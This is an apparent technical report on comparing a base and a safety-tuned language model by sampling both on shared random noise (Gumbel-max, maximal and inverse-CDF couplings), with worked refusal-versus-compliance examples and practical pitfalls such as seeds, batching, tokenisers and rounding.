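# Comparing Language Model Versions by Sampling Both on the Same Random Noise

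## Why two versions of a model give different text

Coupled sampling compares two language models, or two versions of one model, by giving both the same random numbers as they generate text, to take chance out of the comparison. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same model may give two different answers to the same question. When a new version answers differently from an old one, it is therefore hard to tell whether the new training had anything to do with it. This matters to safety researchers, who want to know which behaviour changes when developers retrain a model to refuse dangerous requests.

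### From a prompt to a token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A separate piece of code, the sampler, draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text. The calculation then repeats on the longer text until the sampler draws a special token that ends the reply.

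*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, gives a toy customer-support example with four possible next tokens. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, so most draws select looking up the order and about one in fifty selects denying the request. One way to draw a token is to lay the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generate a random number in that range, and take the token whose stretch contains it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a stick cut into pieces. The network only determines where the stick is cut, and under controlled conditions the cuts are the same every time for the same text, so the randomness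 comes from the throw.

Several settings recut the stick before the throw. Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

In the support example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order from 0.637 to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. As the temperature approaches zero, the procedure approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and uses no randomness. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains that top-p is used because a fixed k lets in gibberish when a few tokens have nearly all the probability and cuts off reasonable options when the probability is spread more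 widely.

These settings change the distribution, so a fair comparison of two models has to hold them equal. Outsiders cannot always do so. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, top-p and top-k.

The random numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output behaves like chance for practical purposes. A seed sets its starting state, and the same seed yields the same sequence of numbers. Hydari and Iqbal use this to show that sampling is repeatable in principle. If two copies of a model have the same prompt, settings and generator state, they compute the same distribution and receive the same random number, so they pick the same token. They then start the next step with the same text and generator state, so by induction the two replies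 match to the end.

The copies must also use the same random number at each token position. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, point out that using the same seed is not enough if someone feeds half of a finished reply back in as input and restarts from there. The generator begins its sequence again, so the random numbers first used at the start of the reply are now used for tokens in the middle.

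Equal logits are harder to guarantee than the induction suggests. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, and a change in the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran two models five times each under greedy decoding, where seeds should make no difference. Llama 3.1 8B gave byte-identical replies on 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B on only 17.6%.

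### Base and tuned models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more selective set of examples. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a large body of text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make a model decline harmful requests. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

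In this report, the base model is the version before the training step being studied, and the tuned model is the version after it. (Many researchers use "base model" only for a network with no fine-tuning.) The two models have different weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. If the prompt and sampler settings are the same, different weights can affect the text only by changing the logits. So if safety training has changed what a model writes, it has changed the next-token distribution at some point in the text.

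For short answers, a researcher can use token probabilities to calculate the difference between versions without sampling error. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models for a random whole number between 1 and N. For each number, he multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model then stops, and added the results for the number's two usual spellings, with and without a leading space. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that gave usable answers, the tuned model spread its probability less evenly. For numbers up to 30, the tuned Gemma 3 4B put nearly all of its probability on 17 once the reply had begun with "Answer: ". The base models were given a differently worded prompt with two worked examples, which may explain some of the difference, but the wording alone seems unlikely to produce an effect that large.

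Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of just twenty tokens. That is too many to list, so we can't compute how likely a model is to comply with a request for, say, bomb-making instructions by adding up the probabilities of the replies that comply. We have to estimate it from a sample of replies, and the estimate depends partly on chance.

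### Two copies of one model

The effect of chance is easiest to see when the two models are identical. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, imagine an evaluator who compares two models on a benchmark without knowing that they are copies of the same model. Each copy samples independently, so on some prompts one answers correctly and the other does not. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly one copy gets it right is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. With enough replies the averages will converge and the evaluator will conclude that the models are equally accurate, but a reader going through individual pairs of replies would still find many differences to explain.

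Whether a model refuses a prompt can also depend on the random seed. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and had another model label each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 1.0, with only the seed changing, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across five replies. These figures overstate how often the seed alone would change a refusal between two replies. Two replies would disagree less often than five, and some of the label changes depend on the loosely defined "partial help" category. Even under greedy decoding, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts received more than one label, because of numerical variation and because the judge model sometimes labeled identical texts differently.

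Even so, a good deal of random variation remains, more on some topics than others. For Llama 3.1 8B, with replies pooled over four temperatures, 89% of the copyright-related prompts fell below Larsen's threshold for a stable decision, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts did. Borderline requests are a natural place to look for effects of safety training, but they are also where the same model is most likely to respond differently from one sample to the next.

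Suppose a base model complies with a request and its tuned version refuses. Training may have made refusal more likely. It may equally have changed nothing relevant, and the replies may differ only because the two samplers drew different random numbers. Most of the visible difference may also come from earlier text in the replies. Once the replies differ at one token, the two networks have different inputs, and even identical networks would then compute different distributions.

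Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the effect of earlier text with a model asked for its favourite colour. After answering "blue", the model mentions the sea, but if "blue" is replaced with "purple", it mentions lavender instead, even though the model itself has not changed. In a long reply, one chance difference near the start can change hundreds of later words, and an ordinary side-by-side comparison can't distinguish those changes from ones caused by training.

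### Pairing the draws

To separate changed probabilities from luck it helps to have a measure of the change itself. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. Ansari measures each model's distance from the uniform distribution over the numbers. For Gemma 3 4B, with numbers up to 30, that distance is 0.135 before tuning and 0.966 after it, which is close to the maximum possible for 30 numbers. The base and tuned distributions must be at least 0.83 apart, by the triangle inequality.

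The other tool is the coupling, a way of drawing from two distributions jointly so that each draw, taken alone, still follows its own distribution. Drawing independently is one coupling. Levin (2010) gives another in the lecture slides *Coupling*, for distributions with two outcomes. It uses the same random number between 0 and 1 for both draws.

Take a prompt where the first token can only be "Sorry" or "Sure". The base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and the tuned model gives it 0.7, a total variation distance of 0.1. Under the shared scheme a single random number U goes to both samplers, and each picks "Sorry" if U is no larger than its own probability for that token. The four possible pairs then come up this often:

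| Base model, tuned model | Independent draws | One shared number |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry, Sorry | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Sorry, Sure | 0.18 | 0 |
| Sure, Sorry | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Sure, Sure | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In both columns, the base model's "Sorry" rows add up to 0.6 and the tuned model's add up to 0.7, so someone who saw only one model's output could not tell which scheme was in use. As Corvelo Benz and colleagues put it, coupling changes only how the outputs are paired, and each model keeps its own range of replies.

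Independent draws from the two models differ 46% of the time. Draws that share the same noise differ 10% of the time, which is exactly the total variation distance. Levin's slides state the general result that no coupling can bring disagreement below that distance. If the tuned model is replaced with a second copy of the base model, shared draws never differ, but independent draws differ 48% of the time, slightly more often than when the models were different. On this prompt, the independent disagreement rate is misleading because it falls when training changes something.

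Using the same random number for both models makes a difference in their tokens stronger evidence that the models differ. If both samplers are given the same text, settings and number but pick different tokens, their distributions must differ, barring rounding errors like those Larsen ran into. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the distributions are the same. The tuned model in the example is more likely to say "Sorry", yet both models pick the same token in nine shared draws out of ten.

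Real vocabularies have far more than two tokens, and there are many ways to share noise across them. The usual choice is Gumbel-max sampling, which adds a separate random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the largest sum. Real replies also run to hundreds of tokens, and the inference from a shared draw holds only until the two replies differ, because after that the models no longer have the same preceding text. Researchers would like to take a base model, a safety-trained version of it and a prompt, and find exactly where in the reply the training changed the behaviour. The question is whether shared noise can show this.

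## Choosing one token from shared noise

One shared random number was enough to couple two models as tightly as possible when the only tokens were "Sorry" and "Sure". For a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens, how tightly the models are coupled depends on how the sampler uses the randomness to choose among them. With Gumbel-max sampling, two models that use the same list of random numbers will often pick the same token, even though neither sampler uses the other model's probabilities.

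### The Gumbel-max trick

For each token i, the sampler draws a number U between 0 and 1 and converts it to G = −ln(−ln U). Numbers made this way follow the Gumbel distribution. Nearly nine in ten of them lie between −1 and 3, and the tail above is longer than the tail below. The sampler adds one such number to each token's logit z and picks the token with the largest sum:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + G_i)$$

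This procedure picks every token with exactly its softmax probability. Machine learning researchers have used the trick for many purposes, which Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021) survey in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*. The proof is short if we treat the draw as a race. Write E for −ln U, which is a random waiting time that exceeds t with probability e^(−t), and write w for e^z. Then

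$$z_i + G_i = z_i - \ln E_i = -\ln\!\left(\frac{E_i}{w_i}\right),$$

so the token with the largest sum is the one with the smallest E/w. Call that its finishing time. Token i is still running at time t with probability e^(−w_i t), and it wins if it finishes at some time t while all the others are still running:

$$\Pr[i \text{ wins}] = \int_0^\infty w_i e^{-w_i t} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-w_j t}\, dt = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

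The right-hand side is the softmax. Multiplying every w by the same constant rescales all the finishing times equally, so the same token still finishes first and the probabilities can serve as the speeds. The sampler applies temperature and top-k or top-p truncation to the logits before adding the noise, so the proof applies to the adjusted distribution.

### Two models, one list of numbers

To couple the base and tuned models, the evaluator draws one list of Gumbel numbers and gives it to both samplers. Each sampler adds the numbers to its own model's logits and picks the token with the largest sum. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) calls this a Gumbel-max coupling. The coupling is valid because the proof above applies to each model separately.

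For example, the reply to a borderline request might begin with "Sure", the "I" of "I can't help with that", or "Here". The base model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Safety training changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.5.

The logarithms of the probabilities can replace the logits. Suppose the noise is 0.9 for "Sure", 0.2 for "I" and −0.3 for "Here". The base model's sums are then 0.39, −1.00 and −2.60, so it picks "Sure". The tuned model's sums are −1.40, −0.02 and −2.60, so it picks "I". If the noise for "Sure" had been 3.0, both models would have picked "Sure". Leaving "Here" aside, each model's choice depends on the noise for "Sure" minus the noise for "I". The base model picks "Sure" when this difference is above −0.69, and the tuned model does so when it is above 2.08 (the logarithm of 8).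 When the difference is between those thresholds, the base model picks "Sure" and the tuned model picks "I".

Over many draws, the pairs come up with these probabilities:

| Base model picks | Tuned model picks "Sure" | Tuned model picks "I" | Tuned model picks "Here" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.100 | 0.467 | 0.033 | 0.600 |
| "I" | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| "Here" | 0 | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
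| Total | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 1.000 |

The totals are the two models' probabilities. The diagonal sums to the agreement probability, 0.467 (the 0.467 in the top row is a coincidence). Independent draws would agree only 31% of the time. In 3% of independent draws, the base model would start a refusal and the tuned model would output "Sure", which is the opposite of the change that training made. This never happens with shared Gumbel noise.

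### How often the picks agree

The race also gives the agreement probability. Let p be the base model's probabilities and q the tuned model's. Both models pick token j if j finishes first in both races, which means that for every other token i

$$\frac{E_i}{E_j} \ge \frac{p_i}{p_j} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{E_i}{E_j} \ge \frac{q_i}{q_j}.$$

The larger of the two ratios is the one that matters. So the two conditions together describe a single race, in which token j has speed 1 and every other token i has speed max(p_i/p_j, q_i/q_j). By the result above, j wins that race with probability 1 divided by the sum of the speeds. Adding up over all tokens that both models can produce,

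$$\Pr[\text{agree}] = \sum_j \frac{1}{\sum_i \max\!\left(\dfrac{p_i}{p_j}, \dfrac{q_i}{q_j}\right)}$$

For "Sure" the speeds are 1, 8 and 1, which gives 0.100. For "I" they are 2, 1 and 1/3, which gives 0.300. For "Here" they are 6, 8 and 1, which gives 0.067.

Several groups arrived at this formula while working on different problems. In *Maximally Consistent Sampling and the Jaccard Index of Probability Distributions*, Moulton and Jiang (2018) wanted a quick way to find similar web documents. In *Pairwise optimal coupling of multiple random variables*, Angel and Spinka (2019) were working on a question in pure probability. In *Pairwise Multi-marginal Optimal Transport and Embedding for Earth Mover's Distance*, Li and Anantharam (2019) pointed out that information theorists had already studied the same construction under another name. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2025) applied it to language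 models in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*.

Two bounds follow in a line each. Write TV for the total variation distance. The sum of speeds for token j is at least 1/p_j and at least 1/q_j, so the models agree on j with probability at most min(p_j, q_j), and these minimums add up to 1 − TV. In the other direction, no speed is larger than max(p_i, q_i)/min(p_j, q_j), and the maximums add up to 1 + TV. Hence

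$$\frac{1-TV}{1+TV} \;\le\; \Pr[\text{agree}] \;\le\; 1-TV$$

In the example, the limits are 0.333 and 0.5, and the actual value of 0.467 is fairly close to the upper limit. The models agree on "Sure" and "I" as often as any coupling allows, so the whole shortfall comes from "Here". Both models give "Here" a probability of 0.1, but they pick it together only 0.067 of the time. When the base model picks "Here", the tuned model picks "I" instead a third of the time, because training made "I" more likely. So a switch away from a token does not mean that training made that token less likely.

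Moulton and Jiang's algebra shows where such losses arise. When tokens are ranked by the factor by which training changed their probability, those at the two ends always reach their ceiling, and only those in between can fall short. Tokens with the same factor behave like a single token. If safety training cut the probability of every compliant opening by one factor and raised that of every refusing opening by another, the coupling would therefore be as tight as possible, regardless of vocabulary size.

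Angel and Spinka show that agreement reaches the lower bound only if each token either has the same probability in both models or has probability zero in one of them. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but top-k and top-p truncation do, so truncation can bring agreement closer to the bound.

The bounds also let an evaluator estimate the total variation distance from the tokens alone. If two models disagree on a fraction d of draws from the same pair of distributions, the distance is between d/(2 − d) and d. In the example, the disagreement rate is 0.533, so the distance is between 0.364 and 0.533, and the true value is 0.5. Fanucci and El Hassani (2026), in *Gumbel Substitution*, use the bounds this way to check text from outside machines whose reported probabilities they have no reason to trust.

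### Maximal coupling

Maximal coupling always achieves the highest possible probability that the two models choose the same token, 1 − TV. Angel and Spinka trace the result to Wolfgang Doeblin's work in the 1930s. The procedure draws a token from the base model and keeps it for the tuned model with probability min(1, q/p), where p and q are the base and tuned models' probabilities for that token. If the token is not kept, the procedure draws the tuned model's token from those that gained probability, in proportion to their gains.

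In the example, the tuned model always keeps "I" and "Here", and it keeps "Sure" one time in six. Otherwise "Sure" becomes "I", the only token whose probability rose. The joint table then has 0.1 for "Sure" with "Sure", 0.5 for "Sure" with "I", 0.3 for "I" with "I" and 0.1 for "Here" with "Here". The models agree half the time, and every disagreement is a change from complying to refusing. This arguably shows the effect of this training step more clearly than the Gumbel table does.

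*A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) notes that a maximal coupling need not be unique. The probability that both versions choose a given token is fixed at min(p, q), but when several tokens lose probability and several gain it, there can be many ways to match those that lost with those that gained. The two-step procedure matches them at random.

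The practical drawback is that the second step needs both distributions at once. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, says this means running the network one extra time per step when replaying an earlier run, and recommends doing so. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, apply the same keep-or-redraw rule to whole replies when they compare training checkpoints. They need the probability of the complete reply under both models. They also have to limit the number of attempts, because the redrawing step proposes replies until one is accepted.

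Maximal coupling also makes the tuned model's token depend on which model it is being compared with. Daliri and colleagues observed this in speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small one, the drafter, propose tokens for it to check. The standard method uses maximal coupling. When they asked a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model whether NP-hard problems can be approximated efficiently, it gave three different replies on the same seed, one without a drafter and one with each of two drafters. With Gumbel noise, the reply was the same every time. An evaluator who uses Gumbel noise can therefore save the seed and the base model's replies, and compare a new tuned version later without running the base model again.

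### Comparing more than two models

Developers usually have several checkpoints to compare, and no coupling can be maximal for every pair. Angel and Spinka give an example with three models and three tokens. Each model leaves out a different token and splits its probability evenly between the other two. Every pair is at distance 0.5, so a maximal coupling would make each pair agree half the time. The three models can never all pick the same token, since each token is missing from one of them. At most one of the three pairs can therefore agree on any draw, so the average agreement across pairs is at most 1/3.

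That equals the lower bound (1 − TV)/(1 + TV) for a distance of 0.5. In *Optimality of Correlated Sampling Strategies*, Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues (2016) studied the problem as a game in which two players, each knowing only their own distribution, use shared random numbers to try to name the same item. They proved that no strategy has a better worst-case guarantee than this bound. Daliri and colleagues later found a shorter proof that extends the three-model example.

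A worst-case result does not rule out a scheme that beats Gumbel noise on ordinary distributions. Moulton and Jiang proved that Gumbel noise is Pareto-optimal, meaning that any scheme with higher agreement on one pair of distributions must have lower agreement on some other pair. They also proved that Gumbel noise agrees at least as often on this second pair as on the first.

Their argument can be followed on the example. For a token that falls short of its ceiling, here "Here", they build a third distribution from the speeds in its race. The speeds 6, 8 and 1 give "Sure" 0.400, "I" 0.533 and "Here" 0.067, which might be a checkpoint from partway through the training. On shared Gumbel noise, this checkpoint agrees with the base model 76.7% of the time and with the tuned model 70% of the time, both the maximum possible. Now consider three events:

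- The base model and the checkpoint both pick "Sure" (probability 0.400).
- The tuned model and the checkpoint both pick "I" (probability 0.533).
- The base and tuned models both pick "Here" (probability 0.067).

No two of these events can happen on the same draw, because some model would have to pick two tokens. Their probabilities add up to 1, so a scheme that makes the base and tuned models agree more often on "Here" has to make one of the other events rarer. The checkpoint's agreement with the other models was already at its maximum, so more agreement on other tokens can't make up for the loss.

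Moulton and Jiang also describe a scheme that makes this trade by arranging the tokens in a tree and running a race at each branch. If the first race is between "Here" and everything else, and a second race decides between "Sure" and "I", then the base and tuned models agree 50% of the time, up from 46.7%. But the checkpoint's agreement with the base model falls from 76.7% to 75.2%, and with the tuned model from 70% to 68.1%. For an evaluator who cares about only one pair of models and can run both together, maximal coupling has no disadvantage. The theorem matters more when the same noise must be used for a whole series of versions.

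### Weighted MinHash

Before Daliri and colleagues, the standard method for sampling without communication was Weighted MinHash, which comes from the same work on finding near-duplicate documents. In its simplest version, each token has a slot of length 1 on a line, filled from the left up to the token's probability. The sampler throws darts at random points on the line and chooses the token whose filled part is hit first. Two models share noise by using the same darts. With 100,000 tokens, the line has length 100,000 but the filled parts have a total length of 1, so it takes 100,000 throws on average to hit a filled part, although faster versions exist.

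Daliri and colleagues derive the exact agreement probability:

$$\Pr[\text{agree}] = \frac{1 - TV + \sum_i |p_i - q_i| \min(p_i, q_i)}{1 + TV}$$

In the three-token example this is 0.7/1.5, or 0.467, the same as for Gumbel noise. The two methods tie because only two of the probabilities changed. Daliri and colleagues prove that, for any pair of distributions, models agree at least as often with Gumbel noise as with Weighted MinHash, and strictly more often in nearly all cases where at least three probabilities differ. Angel and Spinka had proved the same inequality for an equivalent pair of couplings. If one model has probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 and the other has 1/3 each, the models agree with probability 0.667 under Gumbel noise, which is the maximum possible, and 0.583 under Weighted MinHash.

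Daliri and colleagues had Gemma 2 models with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters answer three technical questions. At each of 32 token positions per question, they drew 20,000 pairs of tokens with each method. The two tokens matched more often with Gumbel noise than with Weighted MinHash throughout, and the match rate with Gumbel noise was often close to 1 − TV. *Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2025) found Gumbel noise comparable to maximal coupling in image generation. The Gemma experiment compares models of different sizes rather than one model before and after training, but the agreement probability depends only on the two distributions, so there is no obvious reason for fine-tuned pairs to behave very differently.

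### One number for the whole vocabulary

The simplest way to share noise is the one that worked for "Sorry" and "Sure", with a single random number for both samplers. Statisticians call this inverse-CDF sampling, because it looks the number up in the running total of the probabilities, the cumulative distribution function. The models agree on a token when the number falls where that token's two stretches of the line from 0 to 1 overlap. Mahale gives the general formula, with P and Q for the running totals:

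$$\Pr[\text{agree}] = \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ \min(P_i, Q_i) - \max(P_{i-1}, Q_{i-1})\bigr)$$

With the tokens in the order "Sure", "I", "Here", the overlaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. They add up to an agreement of 0.5, which is higher than with Gumbel noise and the same as with maximal coupling. If a programmer lists "Here" between the other two, its stretch runs from 0.6 to 0.7 in the base model and from 0.1 to 0.2 in the tuned model. Those stretches don't overlap, so agreement falls to 0.4 even though neither model has changed.

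Some samplers sort the tokens by probability first, which can be worse. The base model's order is then "Sure", "I", "Here", and the tuned model's order starts with "I". If the sampler breaks the tie between the tuned model's other two tokens by putting "Sure" first, the models choose the same token on 30% of draws, slightly less often than they would with independent noise. On another 10% of draws, the base model chooses "I" and the tuned model chooses "Sure", the reverse of the change that training made. Mahale found that sorting can also help when both models put most of their probability on the same few tokens.

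Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use the same kind of reordering to show that identical probabilities can lead to different pairings. This does not affect studies of each model's output alone. But claims about what a changed model would have written in the same case depend on the sampling mechanism, as Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*.

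The order becomes a serious problem with a large vocabulary because each token's stretch begins where the probabilities of all earlier tokens end. Many tiny changes early in the list can add up and shift the stretch of a likely token near the end. In Mahale's simulations with artificial distributions at a total variation distance of 0.18, maximal coupling agreed 82% of the time at every vocabulary size. Agreement under inverse-CDF sampling ranged from 63% in the best case with 32 tokens to 0.4% in the worst case among vocabularies of up to 100,000 tokens. Mahale warns against reading these figures as estimates for real systems, since they depend heavily on how the simulation changes the probabilities.

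Fanucci and El Hassani measured the effect on a real 9-billion-parameter model. They compared a trainer's copy with samplers running the same model at various levels of numerical precision, counting only positions where the top token had a probability below 0.99:

| Difference between the two copies | Total variation distance | Disagreement, inverse-CDF | Disagreement, Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
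| Same weights, final layer in 32-bit precision | 0.44% | 2.18% | 0.85% |
| Same weights, final layer in 16-bit precision | 1.22% | 3.73% | 1.55% |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 3.18% | 8.06% | 3.88% |

Inverse-CDF sampling produced more than twice as many disagreements as Gumbel noise in every row, and they were spread unevenly over subjects. On instruction-following tasks, the match rate was about 9 points lower than on mathematics and code, and an early version of the checks rejected 55 of 64 groups of replies from honest machines. With Gumbel noise, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. A researcher looking for the effects of safety training could easily have mistaken the 9-point gap for a real difference between subjects.

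Sharing Gumbel noise makes two models disagree more often than necessary. In the first row of the table, the disagreement rate is nearly twice the total variation distance, close to the upper bound, while in the last row it is only about a fifth higher than the distance. When two models are almost identical, maximal coupling would therefore avoid up to half of the differences that appear on shared Gumbel noise.

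## Generating whole replies on the same noise

One list of Gumbel numbers couples two models for one token. A reply of several hundred tokens needs a new list for every token, and both models must use the same list at the same position. The arithmetic stays simple, and most mistakes come from keeping track of the lists or from the software that runs the models.

### The procedure

To generate one pair of replies, the evaluator goes through these steps:

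1. Pick a seed for the pair.
2. At position t of the reply, generate one Gumbel number for every token in the vocabulary, in a way that depends only on the seed and on t.
3. Run the base model on the prompt and its own reply so far, add the numbers to its logits, and append the token with the largest sum.
4. Run the tuned model on the prompt and its own reply so far, and add the same numbers to its logits.
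5. Move to position t + 1. Each reply ends when its model picks the end-of-reply token.

Generating whole replies on the same noise is a free-running comparison, since each model continues from its own earlier output. In a fixed-prefix comparison, both models get the same preceding text at each position, usually from the base model's finished reply, and the evaluator compares the tokens they pick. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that a network can process a finished text in one pass and return the logits for all positions at once, often with three to five times the throughput of generating it token by token.

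The evaluator may want to run the tuned model weeks after the base model, so the noise has to be reproducible. Saving the noise itself is wasteful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a reply of 1,000 tokens uses 100 million Gumbel numbers, or 400 megabytes at four bytes each. Chatzi and colleagues save the internal state of the random number generator at each position and regenerate the numbers when they need them. In the software library PyTorch a state is 16 integers, so the same reply needs 16,000 integers, however large the vocabulary. (If nobody saved the states, it is still possible to draw noise that fits the finished text, but not to know which noise produced it.)

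Corvelo Benz and colleagues save even less. They start both models' random number generators from the same seed, which works as long as both runs use random numbers at the same rate.

### When the same seed gives different noise

A seed fixes the order of the random numbers but not which token of which reply each number goes to. Restarting from the middle of a reply can misalign the numbers between the two models, and so can batching. In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, all requests without their own seed draw their noise in a single call. If the tuned model's replies are shorter than the base model's, its batches soon contain a different mix of replies, and a given number may go to a different reply.

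A more robust design computes each random number directly from its position. SGLang, another open-source server, does this in its deterministic mode. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the developers replaced PyTorch's standard sampling function, whose results change with batching, with one that generates Gumbel noise from a seeded hash. vLLM instead gives each seeded request its own generator, which advances by a fixed amount per token.

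Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, measured how misaligned noise affects whether a model reproduces its own replies. They took 24 replies from each of two small models, rebuilt the noise from the seed, and fed the replies back through the models. With the right noise, the models picked about 98% of the original tokens. With the noise for the next position, which worked no better than noise from an unrelated seed, they picked a little over a fifth, mostly tokens that were the most probable choice anyway. For tokens that had not been the model's top choice, the match rate fell from at least 97% to 4%.

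### Tokenisers and chat templates

A tokeniser gives every token in its vocabulary a numerical id, and the sampler attaches noise to ids. If two models use different tokenisers, the same noise lands on different pieces of text. Liu and Han give an example from 800 continuations of different prompts, all sampled with one seed. At step 14 the noise favoured the id that stands for "in" in StableLM-2-1.6B, and the model wrote "in" there 262 times, where about 5 would be normal. SmolLM3-3B and OLMo-2-1B come from other developers but use the same id for "in", and they wrote it 281 and 268 times. In StableLM-3B, from the same family as the first model, that id stands for other text, which the model wrote only once at that step.

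Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the tokeniser, so this mostly affects comparisons between model families. Developers sometimes add a few special tokens, but that should be harmless in vLLM, where Liu and Han found that the noise for the first 32,000 ids was identical for vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Other samplers may assign random numbers to token ids differently.

For models with different vocabularies, Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting both into models that write one character at a time. This requires adding up the probabilities of all the ways a text could continue, which can only be done approximately. They warn that the conversion might change which model performs better.

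Chat templates, the text that software puts around a user's message to show who is speaking, cause a similar problem. A chat model is trained with a template, but a network with no fine-tuning may never have been trained on one. If each model gets its usual format, a difference in their replies may come from the format instead of the weights, but using the same format for both gives one of them unfamiliar input. The cleanest comparisons are therefore between two versions that already share a template, such as a chat model before and after a round of safety training. If the templates differ in length, the evaluator should count positions from the first token of the reply so that the longer template doesn't shift the noise.

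### Truncation and temperature

With plain Gumbel noise, the pick switches from one token to another only if the second token's probability has risen relative to the first's, a property called counterfactual stability. Chatzi and colleagues note that top-k and top-p sampling can violate this property.

Suppose, for example, that the base model gives "Sure", "I" and "Here" probabilities of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24, where "I" again begins a refusal, and the tuned model gives them 0.40, 0.29 and 0.31. Training has made "I" more likely and "Sure" less likely, so on full Gumbel noise no pick can change from "I" to "Sure". If both samplers keep only the top two tokens, however, the base model keeps "Sure" and "I", while the tuned model keeps "Sure" and "Here". Whenever the base model picks "I", the tuned model has to pick another token, and on about 13% of all draws that token is "Sure". An evaluator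 would see some refusals change to compliance even though training made refusal more likely.

The two truncated distributions do differ in this way, so the sampler is working correctly. But the evaluator is then measuring the effects of the cut-off as well as those of training. In experiments with two 8-billion-parameter models, Chatzi and colleagues changed one token of a reply and regenerated the rest. Reusing the noise still kept the new text closer to the old under both kinds of truncation. Turning truncation off seems safer for locating the effects of training, although the evaluator then studies the models under settings that their users may not have.

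Temperature has to match too. Dividing the logits by T and then adding noise gives the same pick as leaving the logits alone and multiplying the noise by T, so two copies of a model at different temperatures effectively get noise of different sizes. Even with identical settings, two programs can sample from different distributions if they apply temperature and the top-p cut-off in different orders. vLLM applies the temperature first, whereas the algorithm in DiFR applies the cut-off first. In the customer-support example, with top-p at 0.8 and a temperature of 0.5, applying the cut-off first leaves two actions, with original probabilities of 0.637 and 0.202. Applying the temperature first raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869, so only that action remains after the cut-off.

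### Rounding and server load

As in Larsen's greedy-decoding runs, rounding differences can make two copies of a model pick different tokens even on identical noise. The order in which a computer adds numbers can greatly change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation in served models' output to how busy the server is. The server's load changes the batch size, and the graphics chip's programs (called kernels) split up their sums differently for different sizes, which can change the logits. A common explanation had been that the chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but a language model run twice on exactly the same batch gives exactly the same logits. The company sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman"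 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

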